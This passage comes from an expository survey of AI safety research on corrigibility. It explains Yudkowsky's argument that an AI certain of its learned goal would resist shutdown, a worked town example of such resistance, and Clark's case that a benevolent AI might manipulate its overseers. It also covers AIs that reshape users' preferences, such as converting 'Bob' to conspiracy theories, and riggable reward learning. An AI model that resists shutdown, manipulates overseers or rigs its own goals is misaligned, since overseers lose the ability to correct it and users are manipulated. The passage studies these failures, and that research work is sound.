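Ivan Vendrov, who has defended reward uncertainty against Yudkowsky's argument, disputes Arbital's worked example. He reads the AI in it as giving zero probability to people's true utility function. He says that no supporter of the approach would choose such a prior, and that writing a good one is a separate problem from deference. He therefore assumes that the true function is one of the three in the example, and asks whether the AI is correct to think that shutdown would be worse for people. He argues that people benefit from leaving it on if it is correct, and that if it is mistaken, the problem should shrink as AI improves, because more capable systems make fewer mistakes.

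The second half of this reply works for mistakes of fact, such as overestimating how much timber the land would produce. It doesn't work if the AI has the wrong rule for inferring what people want from what they do. A more capable AI would apply that rule more accurately and infer the wrong goal sooner. Vendrov accepts that a capable AI could have faulty code, or that developers might favour systems that get things done over systems with accurate beliefs. He considers these serious problems but thinks "fully updated deference" is a confusing name for them.

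Others who doubt Yudkowsky's argument say that a good Bayesian never permanently stops listening to people. If the AI sees people trying desperately to shut it down, and its model put the chance of that at one in a billion, it should suspect that the model has left something out. A sensible person would, but Bayes' rule can't add a new candidate reward function to the AI's list, which is why Carey's robot with the sign error ignored the order to shut down. An AI that invented new candidates when surprised would do better, but someone would have to design the way it invents them, and that process could go wrong too.

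Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered Vendrov by explaining why people wanted deference. Many of them doubt that anyone can specify a learning process that would reach the right answer even with unlimited data, and they hoped that a corrigible AI would make this unnecessary. Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty doesn't remove the need, because a designer who relies on it still has to specify a process that ends correctly. Vendrov sets misspecification aside, which assumes that someone has solved the problem these researchers most wanted to avoid.

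Christiano still sees room for optimism if learning will take a long time to complete. He understood from a conversation with Russell that Russell believes inferring people's goals may be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so the best current account of human values would always be good enough for the AI systems of the time. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a stopgap for a short period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. Vendrov largely agreed, and thought a stopgap would be very valuable because it would let people use more capable systems safely while they worked on something better.

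### Russell and Yudkowsky

The blogger Scott Alexander drew Russell and Yudkowsky into a direct exchange on the subject. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), he imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. People tell it that if it lets them switch it off, they will make a universe with plenty of the right colour. The AI asks them which colour they like, and once they have told it, it has no more use for them. Alexander says he chose an outrageous goal for clarity, and that the same argument applies to a goal that is 1% or 0.1% different from what people want.

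Russell replied that an AI could reach this position only if its designers had given it a prior in which people certainly want paperclips and only the colour is in doubt. In an assistance game, the AI should start from a weak prior that rules out very little and converge gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously as it learns. He also disputed the point about small differences, arguing that if an AI's final goal gave people at least 99.9% of what the perfect goal would, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

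His claim is true as stated because he measures the error by its results. A small error in the reward function itself is less reassuring, as Marklund and colleagues' example showed.

Yudkowsky answered that MIRI's worry extends to any rule that anyone currently knows how to state. He expects that by the time an AI following such a rule decides further evidence isn't worth collecting, the mean of its distribution will be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He agrees with Russell that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. Looking for one is therefore progress towards an AI that people could trust to act alone, but not towards one they could stop if the rule turned out to be wrong.

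Alexander thinks Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. He says Russell's position makes sense if it can't, and Yudkowsky's makes sense if it can. The results on identifiability and misspecification give Yudkowsky good grounds for saying it can, but they don't show that every rule would lead to disaster. For that claim, he relies mainly on the record of past proposals. According to Arbital's entry, as of 2017 nobody had offered a formal proposal that critics didn't immediately refute.

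### Whether people would still want a switch

Even if the AI were likely to learn the right goal, people might want to keep the power to stop it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion on information gain describes a fully updated AI with a good model as "aligned but not corrigible", and thinks maximising expected utility would then be fine. Yudkowsky agrees it would be fine if the model were perfect. But if the programmers had left out a line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it, and they would have no chance to find the mistake by trying the system and then fix it.

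The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines deference so that an AI can keep deferring to people even when it believes it understands better than they do what is right. It also warns against too much deference. If a powerful AI running a city's electricity grid let a single person decide to shut it down, many people might suffer or die.

An AI that is sure of its goal may have other reasons to listen to people, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention one in a footnote. A robot that knew a person's preferences exactly could still lack a fact that she knows, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. For example, the town's AI might be certain that people want a reservoir but not know that the valley floor is unstable. But by Yudkowsky's reasoning, it would rather ask for this fact and stay switched on.

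Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that when people urgently ask an AI to shut down, their urgency is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. Suppose the town's AI thinks that staying on is worth 40 points more than shutting down, apart from a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would lose a million points. The expected loss from the disaster is 1 point, so the AI stays on. If the programmers' alarm raises the chance to one in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 points, and the AI shuts down. Thorstad is criticising a different argument for expecting AIs to resist shutdown, but his point also shows that an AI doesn't need to be unsure of its goal to take an urgent request seriously. The AI does need a model in which the disaster is possible and counts as bad, so this reply also depends on the AI having learned roughly the right things.

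Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, is less optimistic about an AI with a settled, benevolent goal. Such an AI wouldn't harm the people it exists to help, but it could still gain by making sure they never overrule it, perhaps by manipulating the few who have the power to do so. If 5 people in a town of 20,000 hold that power, they account for only 0.025% of the town's total welfare. Even if the AI sacrificed all of their welfare, the loss would be smaller than the gain from completing 1% more of its goal.

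Clark's calculation assumes that the AI adds up everyone's welfare, that only the overseers suffer from the manipulation, and that the AI sees no benefit in being overruled. The last assumption is the easiest to doubt, because an AI could be certain of its goal but unsure of its ability to achieve it. It would then have a reason to keep overseers who might notice its errors. Clark accepts that the argument doesn't apply to such an AI, and that an AI with real doubts about its objective can prefer to defer.

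### Whether learning without deferring is cheaper

The comparison between 1,800 and 1,200 points depends on how quickly the AI can learn by itself. If it needed 10 years of watching instead of two, it would have only 10 years left to use what it had learned. Staying on would then be worth 1,000 points, so it would shut down. Staying on and shutting down are worth the same when the watching takes eight years. If people are hard to understand just by watching them, deference could last a long time, although a more capable AI would presumably learn faster and also get more out of the land afterwards.

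The figures are also based on a permanent shutdown. Suppose the townspeople would instead spend a year repairing the AI while managing the land themselves, then restart it with the right goal. Shutting down would be worth 60 + 19 × 100 = 1,960 points, more than the AI could get by resisting. An AI with the true goal on its list would welcome the repair. But an AI that had left out the wetland, and realised that the repaired version would create one, would score those 19 years at zero.

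Russell's last reply to Yudkowsky is that staying on to watch is an action the AI can propose, so the theorem from the off-switch game applies to it too. If watching is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it. If it isn't, perhaps because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI has some doubt about whether people want it to continue, so it has a reason to let them choose.

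This reply is good if the AI trusts people to judge its plan. The town's programmers are already on their way to the switch, and if the AI thought they never erred, it would have to conclude that shutting down was better for the town than staying on. It can consistently resist only if it thinks they have made a mistake or are judging something other than its plan. For instance, they might be reacting to the farms without knowing that the AI means to stop and watch for two years, in which case it could tell them. If they understood the plan and still wanted to press the switch, an AI with a sound model would take this as strong evidence against the plan, but an AI whose model left out what they cared about might decide that they were confused.

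### Corrigibility without reward uncertainty

Some researchers look for a reason for agents to accept shutdown that doesn't disappear as they learn. Benavoli and colleagues did this by ranking compliance above every task. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length, so they don't favour a longer run over a shorter one, however much they know about people. Thorstad reports that agents trained on this principle came close to the intended behaviour in simple grid worlds, but objects that such agents pass up benefits they could provide by running for longer.

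## How changing preferences keep the AI uncertain

If people's preferences are nonstationary, meaning that they change over time so that old evidence loses relevance, new uncertainty keeps arising while the AI resolves the old. The plan for the town's AI to study the townspeople for two years and then have nothing more to learn assumes that their preferences stay the same. How much uncertainty remains depends on how fast preferences change and how well the AI can observe them.

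### Preferences that flip

In the simplest model, a person has one of two preferences and switches to the other with probability h between one step and the next. Suppose the painting robot now paints a room for its owner every day. If it is p sure today that she prefers blue, then before it hears anything new tomorrow, its confidence will be

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h.

Even a robot that is certain of a person's preferences today is only 1 − h sure of them tomorrow (as long as h is below one half). More evidence about today's preferences can't raise this limit, because the remaining doubt is about whether they will change.

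Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, worked out how to combine evidence in this situation. They were studying how people judge noisy signals whose source may switch without warning. If L is the log-odds after the last observation, the amount that carries over to the next step is

L + log[ (1 − h)/h + exp(−L) ] − log[ (1 − h)/h + exp(L) ],

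and the learner then adds the new evidence. When h is zero, the last two terms cancel and evidence piles up without limit, as it did in the coffee example. When L is close to zero, about (1 − 2h)L carries over, so the learner forgets a fixed share of what it knew. When L is large, the carry-over levels off at log[(1 − h)/h], which corresponds to a confidence of 1 − h.

If each drink the owner chooses gives one nat of evidence about whether they prefer coffee or tea, a robot that assumes the preference is fixed would need to see more than 100 teas in a row, after 100 coffees in a row, to conclude that its owner prefers tea. A robot that allows for a 2% chance each day that the preference switches would need four. But however many coffees the second robot sees, it never becomes more than about 97% sure of what its owner will prefer the next morning.

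The painting robot phones its owner whenever it is less than 95% sure of her favourite colour. If it learns nothing between calls, its confidence n days after a truthful answer is

(1 + (1 − 2h)ⁿ)/2.

With h at 0.02, the AI's confidence is 98% one day after a call, 96.1% after two days and 94.2% after three, so it calls every three days. With h at 0.001, it calls every 53 days. If h is above 0.05, it calls every day. If the preference were fixed, it would need to call only once.

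These intervals are for a robot that considers only the room in front of it. An answer also helps with later rooms, so a robot that plans ahead calls its owner more often. With h at 0.02, it does best by calling every two days, which earns 9.30 points a room instead of 9.27. With h at 0.001, the best interval is 10 days, which earns 9.81 points a room instead of the 9.48 from waiting 53 days. In the town example, planning ahead also led the AI to resist shutdown.

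Changing preferences more readily give a robot a reason to keep asking for information than a reason to keep deferring to its owner. Suppose the robot plans to paint a room blue, which it knows was its owner's favourite colour yesterday, and she can only approve or stop the plan. Painting is worth 10 if she still prefers blue and −10 if she doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. Let h be the probability that her preference has changed, and ε the probability that she makes the wrong decision, whatever she prefers. Waiting for her decision prevents an expected loss of 10h(1 − ε) but gives up an expected gain of 10(1 − h)ε. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if h is greater than ε, meaning she is more likely to have changed her mind than to make a mistake.

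### Preferences that drift

Other preferences change gradually. A standard model is the random walk, in which the value U of an action changes at each step by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. The robot observes the current value plus noise with variance r. If the changes and the noise are both normally distributed, the best way to track U is the Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

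Let P be the variance of the robot's belief just before an observation. The observation reduces it to Pr/(P + r), and the next step of drift adds q. The variance stops changing when the two effects cancel:

Pr/(P + r) + q = P,
so P² − qP − qr = 0,
and P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

The variance just after each observation is P − q.

In the earlier example, the value was fixed, r was 4, and the variance fell towards zero. If the value instead changes with a step variance of 0.04 and the noise stays the same, P settles at about 0.42 and the variance after each observation settles at about 0.38. However long the robot watches, it never becomes more certain than it would be after nine or ten observations of a fixed value.

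If the robot's mean estimate is 1 and the human never errs, the incentive to defer, Δ, settles at about 0.014. With a fixed value, it had already fallen to 0.000002 after 63 observations. The result depends heavily on how fast the preference drifts:

| Step variance q | Variance after each observation | Incentive to defer Δ at mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 0.093 |
| 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.0018 |
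| 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.000002 |

Even at 0.04, the drift preserves the robot's reason to defer only for actions whose value is in some doubt. Δ is about 0.25 at a mean of 0, but less than a ten-millionth of a point at a mean of 3, where almost any penalty for waiting would lead the robot to act alone.

Drift can also preserve deference to someone who makes mistakes. A robot working for a noisily rational human prefers to wait only while its variance exceeds 2βμ. With β at 0.1 and a mean of 1, the robot with a fixed target stopped waiting after 19 observations. If the target instead drifts with a step variance of 0.04, the robot never stops waiting, and it waits before any other action whose mean value is between 0 and 1.9. If β is 0.5, that upper limit falls to 0.38.

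When the robot can't observe its owner, the variance of its estimate of her preference grows by q at every step. After 100 steps in storage, the variance would be about 4.4, which is more than it started with. The robot would then have good reason to consult her when it came back. A robot that assumed her preference was fixed would be as confident when it returned as when it left.

The two models handle surprises differently. At a step variance of 0.04, the Kalman filter moves the robot's estimate by 9.5% of the gap between the expected and observed values, however large the gap is. If the owner's preference suddenly jumped, the robot would need about 23 observations to make up 90% of the difference. Its variance would stay at 0.38 throughout, because the filter computes variance from q and r, not from the observed values. A robot that assumed drift would therefore be much too confident in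 its estimate for a while after a jump.

### Changes that still allow certainty

Changing preferences don't keep the AI uncertain if the changes follow a rule it can learn. If a robot's owner drinks coffee on weekdays and tea at weekends, the robot can learn the pattern, and its belief then collapses onto one reward function that depends on both the day and the drink. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example, in which someone waiting in a queue cares about fairness at first but pushes in as hunger grows and time runs out. Her priorities change, but if hunger always affects her this way, a single reward function that accounts for hunger describes her throughout.

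Uncertainty also disappears if the changes shrink toward zero. Suppose the variance of the change in the owner's preference at step t is 0.04/t. Her preference can still wander any distance, given enough time, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the robot's variance shrinks roughly as 0.4/√t, and is about 0.004 after 10,000 steps.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, prove a related result about language models trained on preferences that change. If the total change is at most B and the n comparisons arrive at a roughly even rate, the model's shortfall has an upper limit proportional to √B divided by the fourth root of n. For a fixed B, 16 times as much data halves this limit. If preferences keep changing at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to n, and the theorem no longer guarantees that more data will help.

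Whether drift is fast or slow for an AI depends on how often it observes the person. If the robot in the main example made 100 observations per step instead of one, its effective noise variance would fall from 4 to 0.04. The variance of its belief would settle at 0.025, and at a mean of 1 its incentive to defer would be less than a billionth of a point. A system that watches someone all day could be almost certain about tastes that take years to change.

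With perfect observation, r is zero. The robot then knows exactly what its owner wants now but is still unsure what she will want later, and the variance of its forecast grows by q for each step ahead. If she will have to live with a colour for 25 steps, the variance reaches 1 by the end. Asking her today won't reduce this uncertainty, since she doesn't know her future tastes either. The uncertainty gives the robot reason to choose paint that is easy to cover and to make sure she can change the colour later.

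The robot may also learn that its owner's preferences rarely change. Suppose it can see whether she switches, and starts with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely for h, the probability that she switches at each step. After n steps without a switch, its estimate of h is 1/(n + 2), which is 1% after 98 steps and 0.1% after 998. If she never switches, its confidence that she won't switch at the next step approaches 100%. An engineer could prevent this by fixing h at 2%, but the robot's doubt would then come from the engineer's choice rather than the owner's behavior.

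A robot can also make the opposite error. If it assumes h is zero, it will become certain about its owner's preferences even if she changes her mind every month. An AI's uncertainty depends on its model of how preferences change, which may not match how the person's preferences actually change.

### Changing values or learning about them

Son and colleagues write that preferences can shift because of new information, changes in the group of people answering the questions, or social and cultural influences. They cite earlier research for these causes but simulate the shifts in their own experiments, so the experiments don't measure how fast real preferences change.

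Some of these causes may not change what anyone wants. Someone who gives up a food after learning that it makes her ill may have cared about her health all along. If younger people replace older ones in a survey, the average answer can shift without anybody changing their mind. Social influence is more likely to change what a person wants, although she might say she had discovered something she had always liked.

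Some alignment researchers argue that most apparent changes in people's values are really changes in their estimates of their values. On this view, someone who stops liking something should usually say "I thought I liked this, but I was wrong" rather than "I used to like this." Others reply that a person has definite values at any given time and that experience changes those values. The two views make different predictions, but the predictions are hard to test because people seldom keep track of whether their values changed or only their estimates did.

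When a person's estimate of her own preferences changes but the preferences themselves stay fixed, the AI still has a fixed target to learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. In their example, a system recommends films to someone who tries many genres before finding out that she likes thrillers most. The system sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it, so it has to work out her true reward function even though her early choices were partly mistakes.

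They consider two assumptions about how she learns. The weaker one is that she has no regret in the long run, meaning that her average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks to zero. The system can then do well by assuming that whatever she chose last is best. When each choice stands alone, its total shortfall is at most one point more than hers (with rewards scaled between 0 and 1). But no method can always recover how much she values the other options. Once she has settled on thrillers, she may give the system no further evidence about whether she finds comedies nearly as good or can't stand them.

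The stronger assumption is that she is noisily rational about her current estimates, and that those estimates converge on the truth at a guaranteed rate. The system can then recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, by counting how often she chooses each option. Her early mistakes make up a shrinking share of her choices, and the system can infer from her continuing errors how close the options are in value. Its belief therefore collapses to a point estimate, even though her behaviour changed a good deal.

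Under the weaker assumption, the AI may act as if it were certain of the user's preferences while still being uncertain about them. For example, it recommends thrillers every time, and its uncertainty about comedies doesn't affect its recommendations until it runs out of thrillers.

A robot that sees its owner switch once from coffee to tea can't tell whether her tastes have changed or she has learned something about herself. It might be able to tell from a long record of her choices, because discoveries should become rarer as she runs out of things to try, while real changes could continue at the same rate. These two patterns correspond to the two cases above, in which the step variance shrinks or stays constant.

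The designer also has to decide what the robot is trying to learn. Even if the owner's everyday preferences keep changing, what she would want after careful reflection may stay the same. Her welfare might stay the same too, and Hadfield-Menell suggested that welfare is closer to what θ represents in an assistance game. If the target is fixed, the robot could eventually become certain of it and might then treat a sincere change of mind as a mistake.

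### Watching without deferring

If preferences keep changing, the AI is never fully updated. This alone doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument, which doesn't require the AI to stop observing people.

Suppose the town changes its mind about the land every T years. The AI notices each change at once, but has to leave the land idle for two years while it finds out what people want now. The calculation for each period is the same as in the original example, so the AI prefers to stay on whenever T is greater than 5. If the town changes its mind every ten years, staying on is worth an average of 80 points a year, and shutting down is worth 60.

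The AI in this example has a lasting reason to pay attention to people and let them show what they want. It has a reason to accept shutdown only if their wishes change faster than it can learn them. The off-switch game gives a more favourable result because it doesn't let the robot stay on and learn.

Expecting change also doesn't help with goals the AI has never considered. If it thinks the town's preference switches between farms, a forest and a reservoir, it may interpret every objection as a switch from one to another. If the town wants a wetland, the AI will abandon a wrong guess sooner than one that expects a fixed goal, but its next guess will also be wrong.

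An assistant can still depend on people for information if their preferences keep changing. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human's preference may be different in every round. The assistant sees her action before choosing its own and sees their shared reward afterwards, but it never sees her preference. So it learns how to respond to each of her actions. A kitchen robot might learn to make coffee when its owner takes out a mug and to pour juice when she takes out a glass. It would still have to see what she takes out each morning to know which drink to serve.

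For this to work, the human should rarely change her way of signalling, so that the assistant has time to learn it, and the assistant should adapt quickly when she does. The paper's assistant can run a separate copy of an existing method, Fixed-Share, for each human action. Fixed-Share gives more weight to responses that have worked well, but in every round it also moves a little weight back to the others, so a response that has become useful again can recover.

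With these methods, the average reward per round eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee assumes that the human's preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, so it doesn't cover an assistant that influences those preferences. The assistant always needs to see what the human does, but the model doesn't include a way for her to stop the assistant.

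### Setting a minimum doubt by hand

Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, suggested preserving uncertainty more directly, by preventing the probability of any plausible reward function from falling below a fixed level. Another researcher objected, comparing this to a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. If the gambler never lets the chance of choosing a bad machine approach zero, the losses will keep growing in proportion to the number of plays.

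Whether the painting robot has this problem depends on how it uses its beliefs. Suppose its owner always prefers blue, and an engineer sets a floor of 4% on the probability that she prefers green. A robot that picks colours at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, would paint one room in 25 green. Each green room would score 20 points less than a blue one, so the robot would lose an average of 0.8 points a room, and more evidence could not reduce that loss.

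A robot that maximises expected reward would paint every room blue. Its 96% confidence would be above the 95% needed to stop calling its owner, so the floor would make no difference. With a floor of 6%, it would call before every room and always hear the same answer, losing 1,000 points over 1,000 rooms. This assumes that the engineer applies the floor only between rooms. If the floor also applied straight after each answer, the robot would return to 94% confidence, decide to call again, and never start painting.

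A suitable floor also depends on the stakes. With a 2% floor on the probability that a guest has a nut allergy, the expected value of the nut dish could never rise above 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02, so the robot would refuse to serve it even to someone it had watched eat nuts every day for years.

Assuming that preferences can change has a similar effect to setting a probability floor by hand. A robot that expects preferences to flip with probability h at each step always assigns at least h to each preference at the next step. But if people do change at that rate, its uncertainty is accurate and the calls are worth making. The robot can also revise its estimate of h from what it observes, whereas a hand-set floor stays fixed.

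Armstrong intended his floor to help people assess how bad it would be for an AI to adopt the wrong values, not to guide the AI's decisions or training. He imagined two moral theories, each of which rates the other's ideal future as a million times worse than its own, although most people today would be happy with either future. People could come to hold either theory, so he wanted the assessment to keep giving weight to both. The objection about endless mistakes applies to a floor that controls what the AI does, so it has little bearing on this use.

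### Tests of tracking methods

Son and colleagues tested a simple way to follow changing preferences. They started from direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The usual version weights old and new comparisons equally, but theirs multiplies each comparison's weight by a discount for every time step since it was made. With a discount of 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

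They trained Llama 2, a model from 2023, on data with artificial changes spread over 100 time steps. One test used a survey of opinions on global issues and gradually shifted the answers from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The discounted method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, while the usual methods were right about 55% of the time. In another test, one reward model labelled the comparisons before a certain step and a different one labelled them afterwards. The discounted method's advantage reached 20% when most labels changed and the change came late. When 70% or fewer of the labels changed, the methods did about equally well.

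In one set of tests, the researchers calculated the discount from the true date of the change in preferences. A developer with real data would have to choose it without knowing that date. The researchers also found, in a small synthetic problem, that discounts from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy, which suggests the exact choice may not matter much.

Their method tracks changing preferences without keeping any uncertainty. It fits a single model mostly to recent data, producing a point estimate that moves over time, much like the mean of a Kalman filter. In the main example above, where each observation loses about 9.5% of its influence per step, a robot that kept only the mean could follow its owner's tastes just as well as one that also kept the variance, but it would have no reason to ask her anything.

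Cao, Quan and colleagues do keep a distribution. Their agent has several objectives, such as reaching a goal, saving energy and avoiding hazards, and it infers from its last few observations how much weight each should currently have. In a simulated maze with sudden hazards and shortened deadlines, it completed the task 59% of the time, while the best of the main rival methods, which used fixed weights, completed it 1.1% of the time. In a simpler queueing task, the figures were 40% and 25%. These results are averages over ten training runs, with 200 test episodes each.

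However, the agent infers its own priorities, and applying its method directly to a person's would be risky. At each step, it samples several sets of weights from its distribution and acts on the set with the highest predicted score. Training also discourages it from giving weight to objectives it can't currently achieve. An assistant that inferred its owner's wishes this way would tend to conclude that she wanted whatever was easiest to provide.

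Language models can also adapt to changes during a conversation, without further training. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 on a game in which each choice between two planets won or lost 100 coins. At times one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%, and at other times both won half the time. The instructions included a warning that the better planet might change. The odds changed once the model had chosen the target planet in seven of its last ten trials, or after 16 trials at most. Each model played 200 games of 250 trials under each of two schedules, one with a fixed order of changes and one with a random order.

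Gemini, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek nearly always repeated a choice that had just won. After a loss, they switched planets between 4% and 24% of the time, compared with about 50% for people in an earlier dataset. When the better planet changed, Gemini and GPT-5.2 kept choosing the old one for 7 to 11 trials on average and DeepSeek for 20 to 27, while people did so for about three.

Switching less often after a loss isn't necessarily a fault, because even the better planet loses 20% of the time. If the planets swapped about every 12 trials, Glaze and colleagues' rule would have a confident player stay after one loss and switch after a second. Staying with the old planet for 20 trials is harder to defend. Someone choosing at random would win 125 of 250 trials on average. Under the fixed order, DeepSeek won 84, GPT-5.2 won 120 and Gemini won 126. They did better under the random order. Gemini won 136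 trials, almost as many as the people in the comparison, but all three models took longer to abandon the old planet.

The game is a harsh test because it changes as soon as a player figures it out. It also measures how models respond to coins, and they may respond differently to a user whose wishes have changed. But it shows that warning a model about change is not enough to make it adapt quickly.

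People can learn how quickly to adapt. In one of Glaze and colleagues' experiments, participants judged which of two sources had produced each signal, and the chance that the source switched from one signal to the next varied from 5% to 95% in different parts of the session. Nobody told them these rates. The rates that best explained their choices correlated at 0.72 with the true rates, and for 43 of 48 participants, a model with a varying assumed rate fitted better than one with a fixed rate. The participants had hundreds of signals to learn from, whereas the owner of a painting robot might change her favourite colour only two or three times in her life.

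## When the AI can influence the preferences it learns

People's preferences can drift on their own, but an AI that deals with someone every day can also change what she wants. It can then become certain about her preferences by making them steadier, simpler or easier to satisfy, instead of by learning them.

When its owner's favourite colour has a 2% chance of switching each day, the painting robot earns at most 9.30 points a room, because it has to keep phoning her and sometimes still paints the wrong colour. If it could persuade her to love blue permanently, it would paint every room blue, never phone again and earn 10 points a room. Even if it lost 50 points for annoying her, it would be ahead after 72 rooms. Its belief would also collapse onto the correct reward function, because the robot had made her prefer blue permanently.

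Caution can strengthen this incentive, because a penalty for uncertainty falls by the same amount whether the robot asks her what she likes or persuades her to like something. The day after a truthful answer, the robot is 98% sure of her favourite colour, so that colour is worth 9.6 points on average. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance lowers its score to 8.8. A colour she is certain to love scores 10 with or without the penalty, so the cautious robot would gain 1.2 points from making her tastes certain, while the ordinary one would gain only 0.4.

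All of this assumes the robot scores each room by what its owner wants on the day. If it were trying to learn something persuasion couldn't change, talking her into saying "blue" would only make its evidence less reliable.

### Rewards that change with the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this problem. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has these parts:

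- a set S of world states and a set A of actions for the AI;
- a set Θ of cognitive states, where each θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including her beliefs and moods;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for every θ;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state together.

In an assistance game θ stays fixed, but here the AI's action helps determine the next θ. Any θ can be used to evaluate any step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. A history therefore has no single score until the designer decides which θ's evaluations to add up.

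In the paper's main example, an AI decides each day whether to leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist the next day, and leaving him alone turns him back. The original Bob gives 10 points to a day without the theories and −100 to a day with them. The converted Bob gives −100 and 100. Over ten days, the totals are:

| Whose evaluations count | Leave Bob alone | Show him theories every day |
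|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is on each day | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

### Whose preferences count

Scoring each day by what Bob wants on that day gives the AI a reason to convert him. Conversion loses 100 points on the first day and gains 100 on each later day, for a total of 100T − 200 over T days. Leaving him alone scores 10T, so conversion scores higher if T is at least 3. A robot that tries to match its owner's current tastes follows the same rule, and recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time follow it at least approximately.

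Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for people who have two possible reward functions and can't switch back after changing. If the AI can get a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the switch.

Letting the final Bob judge everything is even more permissive. Even with only one day, the AI scores 100 by converting him and 10 by leaving him alone. This approach gives no weight to Bob's earlier objections, though it has some appeal because people often understand their choices better in hindsight. The paper compares it to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

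Using Bob's initial preferences protects him from conversion, but it also keeps the AI's target fixed if he changes. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep showing him the theories, and would convert him back if he ever lost interest. Asking him again every few months might not help, because he would still say he wanted them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticises personalised assistants for taking the preferences they currently infer as their target, and so failing to allow for changes in the user or in society.

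Fixing the AI's target doesn't always keep the person's preferences from changing, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that counts only his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, at −10 points a step under his new preferences.

An AI could also consider only the current step and Bob's current preferences. It would leave the original Bob alone, because 10 is better than −100. But it would serve clickbait to someone who enjoys it today and trusts the site less tomorrow, which an AI with a longer horizon would avoid. A shorter horizon therefore removes the incentive to influence people for later reward, but it can create an incentive to influence them for immediate reward.

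The paper compares eight answers. The most careful, which the paper itself proposes, lets the AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This permits some influence, such as teaching that both the student and the graduate would approve of. In Bob's case it permits none, because each day of conspiracy theories reduces reward by 110 points under the original Bob's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the DR-MDP, concludes that robustness to changing preferences makes alignment trivial unless the designer also specifies how to evaluate the changes. It treats influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself.

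One defense of converting Bob is that he is better off, since he gains 100 points a day instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues reply that this comparison requires scores from different versions of a person to share a scale, which reward learning doesn't establish. Dividing the converted Bob's scores by 20 would give him only 5 points a day, and the AI would no longer convert him.

The paper also applies the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge when she is tired, but once energised she wants one every time. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the numbers can do both. More learning wouldn't help, because the paper assumes throughout that the AI already knows every reward function and how each one changes.

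### Learning processes that an AI can rig

An AI can also steer its own learning without changing anyone's mind by choosing whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) defines a learning process as a rule that turns a complete history of actions and observations into probabilities over reward functions. The process is riggable if the AI's policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, or its probabilities, and the history only provides evidence about those facts.

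Bayesian learning about a fixed θ is uninfluenceable, and therefore unriggable. The AI can influence the goal it learns when the learning rule treats a person's answer as deciding that goal instead of as evidence about it.

In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever career the parent names. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine is worth 1. If the parents always agree, the child learns a fact by asking, but if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the career by choosing which parent to ask.

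In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Asking either one gives an even chance of each career, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the answer still depends on which one the child asks. A chess example shows how an agent could abuse this. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent earns points for winning. Before the toss, however, it can reverse the reward so that it earns points for losing. The chance of each reward function is still one half, but losing is much easier than winning.

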